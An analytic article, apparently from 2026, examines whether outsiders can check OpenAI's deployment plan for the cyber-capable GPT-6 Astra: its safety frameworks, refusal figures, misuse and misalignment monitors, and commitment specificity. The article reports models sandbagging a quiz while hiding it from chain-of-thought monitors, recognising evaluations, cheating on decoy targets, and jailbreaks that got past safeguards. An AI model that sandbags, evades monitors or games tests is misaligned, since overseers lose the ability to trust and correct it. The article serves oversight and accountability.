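# Can outsiders check an AI lab's plan for safely deploying cyber-capable models?

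## What is a deployment plan for a cyber-capable model, and what would it mean to check it?

An AI model is cyber-capable if it can find flaws in software, write exploits (code that uses a flaw to make a program do what its owner never allowed) or carry out intrusions well enough to matter to attackers and defenders. R&D World (2026) reported that since April 2026, AI companies have given only vetted users access to their most powerful models. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos and OpenAI with GPT-5.5-Cyber. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its policy.

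A developer that releases a cyber-capable model usually publishes a deployment plan, which describes who will get the model, which safeguards will be in place, what evidence supports these decisions, and what happens if something goes wrong. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, from training the model to refuse certain requests to securing the servers it runs on. Most of the people who would be harmed if the plan failed work outside the company, and they have to decide how much to trust the plan.

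### Why developers neither withhold these models nor release them freely

Most work on finding vulnerabilities is dual-use, meaning it helps both defenders and attackers. Both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it. Defenders may also need a working exploit, because a security team with hundreds of bug reports wants to know which ones an attacker could actually use. The wording of a request, such as "Find the memory errors in this parser", seldom shows whether the sender plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

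The gains to defenders look large. R&D World reported that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. It also reported that the model flagged more than 10,000 serious zero-days, flaws the software's makers did not yet know about, across roughly 50 partner organisations. But the same model also wrote working exploits on its own.

In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan published in April, OpenAI argues against both limiting advanced cyber models to a handful of approved partners and releasing them without restrictions. It expects advanced cyber capability will almost certainly become available worldwide, because criminals already get useful help from mid-tier models, techniques spread, rivals adapt and open-source alternatives improve. OpenAI therefore argues that the present lead is temporary and is best used to equip defenders first.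 A handful of partners would be too few, it says, because the defenders include small hospitals, school districts and water utilities. Many of these cannot run such a model themselves, so OpenAI hopes to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. It opposes unrestricted release because it would lose its means of spotting abuse and tightening the rules later.

The argument depends on defenders using early access to patch their systems before attackers catch up, and OpenAI's own document gives reasons to doubt that they will. It lists ageing systems that are no longer supported, inconsistent patching, and vulnerabilities throughout widely used open-source components. A hospital gains little from learning about more vulnerabilities in software that its maker no longer patches. OpenAI also sells access to these models, so it is not a neutral judge of how widely to offer them.

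Still, both alternatives have problems that are hard to dismiss. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and the company can't monitor that copy or switch it off. Withholding the model keeps it from criminals, but also from the maintainers of the software they attack. Even a withheld model can do damage from inside a test environment.

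### Where to find the plan

No single document contains a lab's deployment plan for a cyber-capable model. The most general part of the plan is the safety framework, a developer's standing policy that ties levels of capability to required safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

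OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a policy works. It has two capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

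- it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention;
- it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but no outside body has a vote.

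OpenAI's framework covers only severe harms, meaning those that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A ransomware attack that shuts one hospital falls far below that threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety measures deal with lesser harms, so a reader who wants to know how it guards against such an attack has to look beyond the framework.

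A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long example, with two features typical of these reports. OpenAI describes the safeguards section as a public summary of a fuller internal report, from which it has left out details that could help attackers. The company also revised the card after launch, with changes dated September 9, 22 and 29, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to a statement in the card should note which version they read.

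Launch posts are shorter and reach more people. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the same day as the card, reproduces the card's opening summary in seven points and adds little else. Access terms are the conditions a customer accepts. For the more permissive versions of a model, OpenAI's April plan mentions identity verification, legal attestations, security commitments, abuse reporting and monitoring. Most of these are the customer's duties.

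Legal requirements have recently led to another kind of document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says that this framework and its older one together describe its practices, but may define catastrophic risk differently. Anyone who wants to check the plan therefore has to assemble it from separate documents, which may use the same terms differently.

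### The safeguards in the order a request meets them

When someone asks a model for help breaking into a database, the company's systems first check the user's account. The account record may include a verified identity, a declared purpose or past problems, and these determine which version of the model the user gets. Vetted users in a trusted access programme get a less restricted version.

The request then reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse some tasks. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help its rules forbid. The model's refusals can vary by user. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for accounts it considers higher risk, and for those accounts the model refuses most of the dual-use work it would do for other people.

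The next component is a set of classifiers, which are automated systems that sort material into harmful and harmless. Some read the prompt and the answer. Others monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and if a pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the answer until a separate check is complete. Classifiers like these make up a misuse monitor, which looks for harmful requests and blocks the answers.

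Slower monitoring is meant to catch misuse that no single exchange reveals. A user can split an attack into steps that are each permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products, as OpenAI acknowledges in the system card. To detect this, a company has to review past activity and compare it with what it knows about criminal groups. Enforcement often comes after the model's answer has reached the user. The company can cut the user's quota, require a new login, move the account to a lower tier or ban it.

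Developers combine safeguards because each one misses some attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training and classifiers would each stop 90 percent of a certain kind of attack on their own. If fooling the model doesn't make it easier to fool the classifiers, one attempt in a hundred gets through both, but if the same trick works on both, as many as ten in a hundred could. OpenAI says it keeps its refusal training on biological weapons separate from its classifier training so that the two layers do not fail together.

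Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A company that closes the account after the fifth try lowers that chance to about 5 percent, provided the attacker can't open another. So you can't tell much about a deployment's safety from its refusal rate alone.

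Anyone reading a test result therefore needs to know which layers of safeguards were switched on. The production configuration is the model plus the safeguards that ordinary customers encounter. OpenAI acknowledges that its published jailbreak tests of Astra examine the model without those safeguards. An outsider with an ordinary account tests the production configuration, but cannot reliably tell which layer blocked a request.

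Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. Some of that activity will be the defensive work the company released the model to support.

### Two ways for harm to happen

A plan must deal with malicious users and also with a model that acts without authorisation, which can happen without anyone intending harm. For instance, an agent asked to test one system might break into another on the way. OpenAI names both dangers in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of the preparations for the release.

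Malicious users and unauthorised acts by the model call for different arguments. A company can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitors will catch them before the damage grows too large, or that the people with access will not abuse it. For an unauthorised act by the model, the Preparedness Framework offers other arguments: the model cannot carry out such tasks alone, it reliably respects its instructions, overseers would stop it, or it lacks the permissions and connections it would need. Evidence for the first set of arguments does little to support the second. For example, carefully vetting a hospital's security team does not show what the team's agent will do overnight on the hospital's network.

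A misalignment monitor belongs to the second set. It automatically looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself and can stop them. OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's written reasoning and actions as the model works. It does not hold each step for approval, and OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

The pathways sometimes overlap. For example, an attacker can make an honest customer's agent work for them by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. The attacker isn't the user, and OpenAI's framework groups this kind of subversion with misaligned models.

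Unauthorised action can also happen during training and testing, long before launch. In its August 2026 post *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI listed isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring among its controls on Astra's development. A plan that began on release day would leave out these controls.

### Three questions that "checking" runs together

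Checking a plan can mean asking whether it is specific enough that the company could be caught breaking it, whether the company follows it, or whether following it would be sufficient. Homewood and colleagues call a review of whether the company follows its plan a compliance review, and a review of whether the plan is sufficient an adequacy review. They treat vagueness as an obstacle to compliance reviews. If a commitment is vague enough to cover a wide range of behaviour, the review can become a box-ticking exercise, or the reviewer may have to report that they cannot tell whether the company complied.

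An invented company, Fenwick, has monitors that flag customers who may be preparing an attack. Fenwick plans to have a person review every flagged account within 24 hours. The plan is specific enough that anyone can see what would break it. But Fenwick isn't carrying it out, because its reviewers are nine days behind. Carrying it out wouldn't be enough either, because an automated attack takes three hours and on-time reviews would still come too late.

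Now Fenwick rewrites it to say that the company "will take appropriate steps" to review flagged accounts, and an employee glances down the list on Mondays. The attacker still gets through, but Fenwick has kept its word because almost anything would satisfy that wording.

In a third draft, Fenwick promises to suspend dangerous accounts before they can do serious damage. Keeping that promise would solve the problem, but Fenwick has not defined "dangerous" or "serious" and has hired nobody to suspend accounts.

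A careful reader can answer the first question from the text alone. Answering the second requires records, logs and conversations with staff. The third is the hardest because it depends on what attackers will be able to do and how much risk is acceptable. A year without incidents doesn't prove much, since it could result from good safeguards or from luck. A developer can present its answer as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but someone still has to judge the argument.

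### Who the outsiders are

"Outsiders" covers people with very different views of the company:

- The public can read what the company publishes, and what journalists and victims report.
- An independent researcher can send requests to the released model and study the answers, as far as the terms of use allow.
- A customer sees its own traffic, including the tasks that the safeguards interrupted, and the terms it signed.
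- A contracted evaluator, an outside organisation that tests by agreement with the developer, sees the versions the developer hands over, sometimes before release and with safeguards off.
- An embedded assessor works inside the company and can see internal documents, systems and staff, within whatever limits the company has agreed to.
- A regulator sees what the law entitles it to demand, plus anything the company volunteers.
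- A court can order people to produce documents and testify, but only once somebody has brought a case.

Reviewers need the right skills as well as access. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that might review compliance with a safety framework. They judged that specialist AI evaluation firms know the models well but have never done a compliance review, while the big accounting firms have done many but know little about frontier AI. One of their suggestions is to hire both kinds of firm.

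## What do published plans claim, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI published its plan for Astra in instalments. In August 2026, it wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had rated the model Critical and believed the safeguards were good enough for release. It published the system card and a launch post two days later. Some details appear only in the documentation for developers building on the model.

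The table sets the plan's main claims against the evidence that OpenAI has published for them.

| Claim | Published evidence | Who produced it | What an outsider would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity | Benchmark scores; accounts of working attacks on a browser and an operating system | The company's staff, with separate tests by an outside firm | Transcripts, the names of the targets once their makers have patched them, and the results that would put a model over the line |
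| Astra refuses 91.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | A score with a confidence interval, for the model without production safeguards | The company, with prompts from its own attacker models | Sample prompts, separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar attackers, and the same test on the production configuration |
| The misuse monitor catches high-risk requests | Results on a set of deliberately hard cases | The company; its employees and subject experts validated the cases | The miss rate on live traffic, or an independent run on cases the company has not seen |
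| Astra stays within its authorised scope | No attacks on decoy targets; fewer flags in simulated work | The company | Tests that the model cannot recognise as tests, and records from real use |
| Misalignment monitoring covers all tool-using inference | A description of the coverage, with the exceptions in other documents | The company | The share of traffic that falls under the exceptions, the detection rate and the delay |
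| The safeguards suffice for release | A public summary of an internal report | The company's Safety Advisory Group and leadership | The report, the standard it had to meet and an estimate of the remaining risk |

OpenAI's own staff produced most of this evidence. They know the model best, and some of their results are unflattering, so there is no reason to dismiss it. But readers can follow the reasoning much further for some claims than for others.

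### The Critical designation

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an exploit. OpenAI warns in the system card that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one that it recalled from the following year.

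OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra succeeded 31.5 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family that OpenAI rates High, succeeded 5.5 percent of the time. The two versions of the test count success differently, so the drop from 100 percent doesn't measure how much memorization helped, but it does suggest that the perfect score was a poor measure of what Astra can do with an unfamiliar flaw. But Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it hadn't been asked to do and couldn't have done from memory.

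OpenAI's staff also tested Astra on two real targets, a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel (the core of the system). They gave it source code, debugging tools, up to 64 subordinate agents and a goal. Experts could supervise for safety and confirm the results, but could not suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

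OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the finished browser attack but doesn't mention the weaker copy. The omission doesn't change the result, but it hides the fact that a person had to notice the missing defences and send the model back.

It is unclear whether this meets the threshold. The first of the two Critical conditions requires working zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Two targets may not count as "many", and an outside firm that tested Astra saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI does not state which condition it thinks Astra met, though its plain-language summary follows the first. A Critical rating also advertises the model, so a sceptic could say that OpenAI rated Astra too high, although the rating brought delay and expense too. Outsiders have much more to fear from an underrating, because an overrated model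 ends up with more safeguards than it needed.

It would be hard for outsiders to tell if OpenAI had rated a model's cyber capabilities too low, because the card gives no indicative thresholds for the cybersecurity tests. It does give them for the biology tests. On a set of 322 virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31 percent, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 55.78 percent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed GPT-6 Sol below Critical on "the totality of the evidence", and the evidence is uneven. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find flaws in large JavaScript engines, Astra scored 85.4 percent, not far above the 79.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 targets resembling OpenAI's internal systems, Astra broke ten and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one.

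Astra is clearly the stronger model, but outsiders can't tell which of these gaps determined OpenAI's judgment. They would therefore struggle to notice if OpenAI applied a more lenient standard to its next model.

### The 91.5 percent refusal rate

The refusal figure looks like the most checkable claim in the plan. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts that would push GPT models past their refusals, collected the prompts into a fixed set, and counted how many Astra refused. The 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's refusal rate is 88.4 to 94.4 percent, compared with 53.9 to 64.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals are far apart, so the improvement on this set of prompts is real. Their width implies that the set has roughly 350 prompts, if each prompt counts once.

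The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, though. OpenAI says it expected the older models to do badly because attackers designed the prompts to jailbreak earlier models. Part of the 32-point gap therefore comes from testing Astra with attacks made for other models, whereas a criminal who wants Astra's help will design attacks for Astra.

OpenAI tested whether the resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks by taking half the prompts from an attacker whose prompts it had not used in training. That is good practice, but the table of scores OpenAI added on September 22 combines the results for the two halves. If Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attacker, it could have refused as few as 83 percent of the others and still scored 91.5. Publishing the two scores separately would help outsiders a good deal while revealing very little to an attacker.

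The test also left out the production safeguards, as OpenAI acknowledges in the card. *Path to Astra*, where the number first appeared, gives it in a passage about the model layer of OpenAI's defences but does not mention that the other layers were off. The deployed system probably stops more than 91.5 percent of these prompts, but outsiders can't work out how many more without knowing how often the same prompts get past the classifiers.

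In the card's jailbreak test, Astra scored lower on cyber than on any of the other four categories, and cyber is the only field where OpenAI rates the model Critical. By comparison, Astra refused 98.2 percent of the prompts about severe biological harm and 98.3 percent of those about severe violence.

A second evaluation measures how safely the models handle cyber requests drawn from production chats and simulated agent work. On the production chats, Astra scored 0.970 out of 1 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.983. On the most realistic agent tasks, Astra scored higher, at 0.997 to 0.985. OpenAI reports no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. The scores do not appear in either announcement.

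A third test more closely imitates a determined attacker, who sees each answer and adjusts. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. This test is more useful for judging the danger than the one behind the simpler 91.5 percent figure, which got the publicity.

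### The misuse monitor

Astra's misuse monitor has two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation relates to biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is too high.

The reasoner reviews only what the first tier flags, so it cannot correct the first tier's misses. If each tier caught 95 percent of the harmful material that reached it, the whole monitor would catch about 90 percent. OpenAI rightly reports the combined performance of the two tiers.

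The test set is the harder problem. It combines borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators want the system to identify, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI has not seen in production. Subject experts and employees validated the cases. OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, so the scores don't estimate how well the monitor performs in ordinary use. The real attacks in the set are ones that somebody noticed, so it leaves out any that got past both the monitor and the investigators.

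OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitor's performance is comparable to GPT-5.5's. But the model being monitored has moved from High to Critical, so a harmful response that the monitor misses could be more useful to whoever receives it. OpenAI has added other layers since GPT-5.5, notably classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and these may offset the added risk.

False alarms matter as well. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but any monitor that looks for something rare has this problem. That helps explain why OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to "create more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

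Customers can count how often the monitor interrupts them, but only OpenAI can count the cases the monitor misses, and only those it later discovers.

### The decision that the safeguards suffice

The card's safeguards section draws on a fuller internal document, OpenAI's Safeguards Report. OpenAI says this report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

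That is nearly all the public learns about the decision. OpenAI does not say in the safeguards section when the decision was made, or whether the chief executive or a delegate made it. It also does not say whether anyone in the advisory group disagreed, whether the group attached conditions, or whether the board's committee looked at the decision. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about the report, the recommendation and the determination for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it rates High, so a reader can't tell from it whether the first Critical model received more scrutiny than those two.

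The summary does contain a threat model. OpenAI considered three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. For each one, it assessed whether Astra reduces the skill, time, money or effort that an attacker needs. It did not publish its findings, which connect the tests to the conclusion. Readers would judge the safeguards differently if Astra saved a ransomware gang two years rather than two weeks.

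OpenAI's account of its red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) has a similar gap. Here the testers did attack the model with its safeguards on. They could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't, so in that respect the test was harder on the safeguards than a real attack. Known cyber jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, but searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got the system to help with exploit development. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place and continues to test them. It doesn't report how many of these jailbreaks it found, how much help they yielded, or how well the mitigations worked. It does report that one part of the work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours of computing time, which indicates the effort involved but not the outcome.

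OpenAI published its conclusion about the safeguards before it had finished the latest round of testing. In *Path to Astra*, it stated its belief that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and wrote in the same post that it was performing a new wave of red-teaming. The published documents don't show whether OpenAI had found and fixed the new jailbreaks by then, or found them afterwards and reconsidered.

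In a safety case, OpenAI would fill in the missing steps. It might argue, for example, that finding a reusable jailbreak takes a skilled team several weeks, that account monitoring would detect such a team within days, and that the help the team could get before being banned would not be enough to cause any of the three catastrophes. Each step would need evidence, and readers could challenge the weakest one. OpenAI may well have an argument like this in its internal report. In the public version, it lists safeguards and tests and concludes that they are enough, without giving the steps in between.

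### One claim followed through the documents

In the launch post, OpenAI says it has added misalignment monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment. Tool-using inference means running a trained model in a way that lets it act, for instance by executing code or editing files. Most readers would conclude that whenever Astra can do more than answer, it is monitored and can be interrupted.

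But according to the system card, published the same day, OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Chat Completions, one of the APIs developers use to connect their software to Astra. OpenAI's reason is that Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time through this API. That leaves open whether Astra can use tools there without reasoning. If it can, the launch claim is too broad. A developer with an account could test this in an afternoon.

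Another exception concerns stateless requests to the Responses API, each of which arrives with no link to those before it. The monitor does run on these requests, but it can't connect them into a single record of the task or pause the conversation automatically.

The developer documentation gives the most exact account. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, automatic stopping works only if the developer's software uses reasoning that persists between requests, a connection that stays open (a WebSocket), or OpenAI's method of compacting long conversations. Otherwise, the monitor can at most send an alert, and only if the developer has set up a webhook (an address for automatic notices).

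Two days before launch, OpenAI had given a simpler account. It said that if the monitor paused a task in ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, the user might have to review the action, while on other surfaces like the API "the task will stop". Axios repeated this, but it isn't true for stateless requests.

Suppose a payroll company asks an agent to remove duplicates from an old staff database overnight. At 2:00 the agent deletes the live database by mistake and starts on the backups. The monitor raises a flag at 2:01. If the company's software keeps reasoning between requests, the next request returns an error and the backups survive. If the requests are stateless, the company's webhook receives a notice while the agent continues. If they are stateless and the company never configured a webhook, it hears nothing until morning. The live database is lost in all three cases, because the monitor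 doesn't delay the agent's actions and stopping the agent doesn't undo them.

The payroll company would also have trouble finding out afterwards what the monitor had detected. The webhook sends an alert number, which the company uses to fetch the details. The reason for the alert may be blank, including for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain. A field in the alert shows whether OpenAI's system registered a block, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't confirm the agent stopped. OpenAI also says the alerts are not a complete audit history.

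An outsider can check part of this claim. The exceptions are documented, and a developer can test whether a blocked conversation returns the promised error. The detection rate is harder to check, because a month without alerts could mean that the agents behaved or that the monitor missed what they did. Staging a test is also awkward, because the monitor looks for agents that aren't following instructions, and an agent told to delete a database is following them. Only OpenAI knows how much of Astra's traffic is stateless. The exception hardly matters if the share is 1 percent, but if it is 40 percent, "can stop" is a poor description of the monitor.

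OpenAI did publish all of these limits itself, but it made its broadest statement to the largest audience, and the qualifications got more precise as the readership shrank. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its plan should start with the most precise document and work back to the broadest.

### What OpenAI disclosed against its own interest

OpenAI says in one of the launch post's seven points that Astra's monitorability has decreased, meaning that it has become harder for a monitor to tell what the model is doing. This weakens one of the safeguards presented in the same post, the misalignment monitor, which depends on reading the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reported the decrease on the day the rollout began.

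In tests described in the card, OpenAI told its models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters or thinking about something other than the question. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) long, Astra followed the rules 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. A model with as much control over its reasoning as Astra could also keep information out of it.

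OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses caught almost none from either model, even though it could read the whole record. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried this covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

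Other evidence is more reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's systems, a specialised monitor that saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning missed very little. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can disguise long reasoning. All of these tests show what Astra can do when instructed. Without such instructions, it behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planted decoys around very hard hacking exercises to see whether the models would cheat by attacking the decoys. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4 percent of cases and Astra in none.

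Astra's record of zero attacks on the decoys is less reassuring because the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83 percent of tasks, compared with 2.56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the cases in which the model stated this in its reasoning. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

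OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these findings, because few outsiders could have discovered them and a company that wanted only to reassure would have left them out. OpenAI also says it will not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It puts no number on the limit, but promises to share more in the coming months.

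The card's dated change log also helps outsiders, up to a point. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish reliability. The same day, it removed a plot comparing how often models reason about how they will be graded or monitored, saying it wanted to reduce confusion. On September 22, it corrected health scores after finding a misconfigured test and reran updated versions of several alignment tests. In the new version of the decoy test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 55.4 to 59.6 percent, while Astra's stayed at zero.

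The log describes the changes without preserving the old text, so only someone who saved a copy can see the plot that OpenAI removed. A correction in one document may also be missing from another. The card's opening summary now mentions the limits that evaluation awareness puts on the alignment results, but the matching paragraph of the launch post does not.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

A plan for one model can go out of date quickly. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it offers to developers at token prices 20 percent below those of GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). In the new system card, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI again rates the model Critical in cybersecurity. It also rates the model High for AI self-improvement, the first time it has publicly released a model with that rating.

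Jailbreak resistance got worse in the next version. Thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The improvement behind the 91.5 percent figure therefore did not fully carry over, and the figure applies only to GPT-6 Astra. Adjusting the boundaries is also not the same as restoring the resistance, because a model that refuses a wider range of requests will turn down more attackers and probably more defenders.

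OpenAI also narrowed access. In September it had planned to give more defenders access to the less restricted version of Astra over time. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to offer reduced cyber refusals at launch only to a smaller group with separate approval. That may be a sensible response to a weaker safeguard, and it suggests that OpenAI adjusts one layer of protection when another weakens.

A card's wording can change within hours. thezvi reports that OpenAI edited a passage on AI self-improvement on launch day, from roughly "this is coming" to "this might someday happen". Those are the newsletter's paraphrases, and its author thought the difference unimportant. But such edits matter when people later argue about what a company said it expected.

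In the new card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and shows more signs of knowing when it is being evaluated. Monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI released the model anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the wording of the September commitment about monitorability whether the decline stayed within the limit, OpenAI had found the new kind of evidence it said it would need, or it went past the limit.

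## Are the written commitments specific enough that a breach would show?

OpenAI's promise about monitorability is hard to test because the company named no limit. A commitment is testable if a person with the relevant records could say whether the company had kept it. That usually takes five parts:

- a trigger, the event that brings the duty into force;
- a measure, meaning what the company will then do;
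- a standard, clear enough that two people would agree on whether the company had met it;
- a date or deadline;
- a named person or post responsible for it.

If a commitment doesn't say what triggers it, the company can always say that the time to act has not come, and if it sets no deadline, the work can stay "in progress" for years.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains a typical vague commitment. OpenAI writes there that it tailors its safeguards "as appropriate, to mitigate systemic risks to acceptable levels". The same document sorts models into three cyber tiers, of which the upper two closely follow the definitions of High and Critical. A testable version of the commitment could use those tiers. The numbers here are invented:

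> When the Safety Advisory Group places a model in cyber Tier 2 or above, an outside team will spend 300 hours attacking the version customers will get. The company will not release the model if the team obtains working exploits for more than two of 50 flaws chosen in advance. The head of safety systems will publish the result, pass or fail, at least seven days before launch.

Critics of the specific version might argue that even two exploits are too many, or that real attackers have more than 300 hours, but the vague version has no numbers to dispute.

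OpenAI has shown that it can write specific rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post from August, describes a rule for when monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or testing. The system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". That rule has a trigger, a measure, a deadline and three responsible teams. But "expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI describes the rule as its "current implementation", which it can change without notice. Only OpenAI has the logs that would show a late pause.

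### What the SaferAI study found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how specific the industry's commitments are. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency.

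Of the twelve companies in the study, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent. OpenAI scored 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that adopted the group's best provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness today by using what a competitor has already written. The other 46 points are harder to gain because they require commitments that no company in the study had fully made.

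The findings on deployment measures, the safeguards against misuse, matter most for a cyber-capable model already on sale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest on these, with 40 percent each. No company showed that its measures met its own thresholds, and the best score on that criterion was 25 percent. None had set a numerical standard, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a published result like Astra's 91.5 percent refusal rate is good enough.

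Of the twelve companies, only OpenAI and Abu Dhabi-based G42 described any process for outsiders to verify their deployment measures, and both kept the right not to use it. All twelve scored zero on whether they promised to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and one that ignores its own excellent framework would score well. They give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a report on them. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was set at the right level. The scores involve judgment too, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means little. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent,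 but readers can check the reasoning because the study includes the quotations and arguments behind all 780 scores.

The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, so a score of 18 percent is better evidence of how much an outsider could hold a company to than of what share of the necessary safety work the company does.

Both top-scoring companies have since changed their documents. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. By August it was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

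### OpenAI's wording on cyber

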